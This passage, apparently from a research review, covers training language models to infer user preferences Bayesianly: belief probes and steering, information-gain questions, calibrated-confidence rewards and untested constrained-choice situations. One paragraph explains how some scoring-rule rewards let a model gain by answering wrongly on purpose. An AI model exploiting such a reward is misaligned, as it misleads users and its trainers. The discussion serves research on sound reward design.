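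A model can contain information without using it, so the researchers also changed the models' activity directly. They averaged the activity from conversations in which the assistant was confident that the user had a certain preference, such as liking cheap flights, and mixed this average into the activity from other conversations. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change whenever the assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on Bayesian guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The other model scored close to chance, so it seems to make little use of the beliefs it contains. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

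For the last row, the researchers applied the assistant's formula to the beliefs that the probes had read from each model. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the formula scored 0.86, barely better than the 0.84 for the model's own recommendations, so most of its remaining errors come from imperfect beliefs rather than from how it acts on them. The other model would have gained more from the formula, which scored 0.78 against 0.69 for that model's own recommendations.

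The model trained on Bayesian guesses gave its top flight an average probability of 0.74, and the model trained on correct answers gave its own 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian assistant. This gap alone doesn't show that the models were overconfident, because the assistant was right 81% of the time. Its probabilities were lower because its choice rule spreads probability over the flights according to their average scores. In the earlier tests by Qiu and colleagues, the model trained on Bayesian guesses was right 76% of the time after five rounds, so its average confidence of 0.74 seems reasonable. The model trained on correct answers was right only 61% of the time, so its 0.72 was probably too high. These comparisons are rough because the two papers tested the models on different flights.

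The training also does little to make the models match the assistant's confidence. The examples show which flight the assistant recommended but not its confidence, and a perfect imitator would predict every recommendation with near certainty. The correlation of 0.61 might arise partly because the assistant's recommendation is harder to predict when two flights are close. The model could then be uncertain about the recommendation without being uncertain about the user's preferences.

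When some of the user's choices were random, the beliefs that the probes read from both models were more certain than the assistant's. This result would be clearer evidence of overattribution if it were confirmed, but Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the probes caused it, because they had trained the probes only on users who never made random choices.

### Learning what to ask

An assistant that isn't sure what a choice reveals can also ask the user. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian teacher that chooses its own questions. In one of their three tasks, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight features of films. The model asks the user up to ten times to compare two films they have seen, and then recommends one of 40 films they haven't seen.

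The teacher asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the teacher's uncertainty on average. If the user always answers reliably, the best question is the one whose answer the teacher finds hardest to predict. A question with a 50% chance of a "yes" provides one bit of information, while one with a 95% chance provides only 0.29 bits on average.

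The researchers scored each recommendation by the film's place in the user's own ranking, where 0 is the best film and a random pick averages 0.5. Training improved the model's score from 0.50 to 0.10, close to the teacher's 0.07 and better than the 0.16 reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model also needed to write down its beliefs. The successful version estimated the user's weights before each question and scored every candidate film before recommending one. It found the user's favourite film 34.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a version trained only on the teacher's questions and recommendations. The second version's questions were fairly good. Applying an exact calculation to the answers it had collected recovered much of the teacher's success, so it had gathered useful evidence but couldn't accurately infer the user's preferences from it.

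Training on good questions also helped. A model trained with written beliefs, but on a teacher that asked random questions, found the user's favourite film only 17.6% of the time.

Unlike the skill learned from flight training, this one didn't transfer. The other two tasks were guessing a secret word and working out a hidden circuit, and models trained on any two of the three tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model. The two findings may be compatible, because flights and shopping both involve picking the option that suits a user, while films, words and circuits have much less in common.

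Other researchers train models by rewarding useful questions instead of having them copy a teacher. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the user's reply helps a second model predict the right answer. The second model stays fixed during training, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing how that help is measured. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar reward, and both methods depend on simulated users.

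### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer and a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracts a Brier penalty:

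reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a user who has ordered the lentil curry from the full menu has a 0.30 probability of being a committed vegetarian. The table shows the average reward for different answers.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Ordinary reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| Vegetarian | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
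| Not vegetarian | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The ordinary reward already favours the more likely answer, but it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. RLCR also penalises overattribution, since stating 0.90 confidence in a wrong answer lowers the reward much more than stating 0.30.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model with factual questions, sometimes removing the passages needed to answer them. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). RLCR also improved calibration on six kinds of question that the model hadn't trained on, but the model was still far from calibrated on these, with a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 with no training.

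Calibration depends on the choice of penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that two other recent rewards aren't based on proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome, a model that believed the probability was 0.30 would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 0.

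Even some proper scoring rules, when combined with a reward for correctness, can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The log score, for example, penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it replaced the Brier score, the model would earn −0.19 on average for an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0 for an answer it knew to be wrong and stated with zero confidence.

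This problem disappears when the model gives only a probability and has no answer to choose. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast events in the news with each of five proper scoring rules. All five reward honest probabilities, but the log score reduced calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 and the Brier score to 0.057, while a rule that gives most weight to probabilities near one half reduced it only to 0.095. The difference could matter for user profiles, where many useful probabilities are low, such as the 0.105 for a curry order from the bare menu.

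An assistant may also need to consider several explanations for a choice at once. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. In a test of medical diagnosis, sets of three answers contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three responses from a model trained to give one answer. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, down from 55%. For the curry order, such a model might list vegetarianism, a liking for lentils and a wish for something light, with a probability for each.

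A well-calibrated probability can hide whether people differ from one another or each person's responses are mixed, which an assistant needs to know. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Van Gogh painting that half of viewers find peaceful and half find sad. The same 50% would be correct if every viewer were torn between the two feelings. Likewise, a 50% chance that a user will order a vegetarian lunch could mean that half of such users always do, or that all of them do half the time. An assistant would learn a lot about the user's lasting preferences from one more order in the first case and nothing in the second.

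One method trains a model to list the beliefs people might hold, estimate how common each one is, and predict what people who hold it would choose. Bayes' rule then divides the credit for each real person's choice among the beliefs that could have produced it. On surveys and similar tasks, the method predicted different groups' answers with up to 44% less error than the best alternative. But it describes how groups of people answer one question and doesn't follow a person from one choice to the next.

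### Situations missing from the training data

None of this research trains a model to treat a constrained choice as weaker evidence of a user's preferences. The simulated traveller always chooses freely among three flights, with no employer's budget, preselected default or friend to book for. The film task has no such pressures, nor do the factual questions and news forecasts used with scoring rules.

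Training on thousands of the flight conversations could even teach a model to treat every choice as evidence of a lasting preference. Each conversation begins with the user saying that "these preferences remain the same" and telling the model, "Do not say you need more information." Both statements suit the task, because the simulated preferences never change and the model has to recommend something. What a model learns from the flight task can carry over to shopping, but nobody has tested whether the assumption of lasting preferences carries over too.

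Adding situations to the flight task would be simple. Suppose an employer's travel policy makes 90% of users take the cheapest flight, regardless of preference. If the flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest, the probability that the user prefers cheap flights should rise from 0.40 to 0.42, compared with 0.86 for a free choice. A Bayesian teacher that accounted for the policy could demonstrate both inferences, and a model that imitated it would have to use the description of the situation to get them right.

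The designers of a simulation have to decide what share of people comply with a policy or keep a default, and a figure like the 90% is difficult to choose. A model trained on the wrong figure would learn to discount those choices as evidence of preference by the wrong amount. The same uncertainty about compliance left the original essay experiment unresolved.

Training on real choices with a scoring rule would avoid that decision. The model would be given one choice and its situation, predict the probability of what the person will choose later without the constraint, and receive a reward based on what the person then chose. Models that learn from users' later book ratings already do part of this, but those records don't show whether a reader chose the book or had to read it for a class. The lunch experiment proposed earlier would record both the request from staff and the later free choices,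 so its data could be used for both training and testing, with different participants for each.
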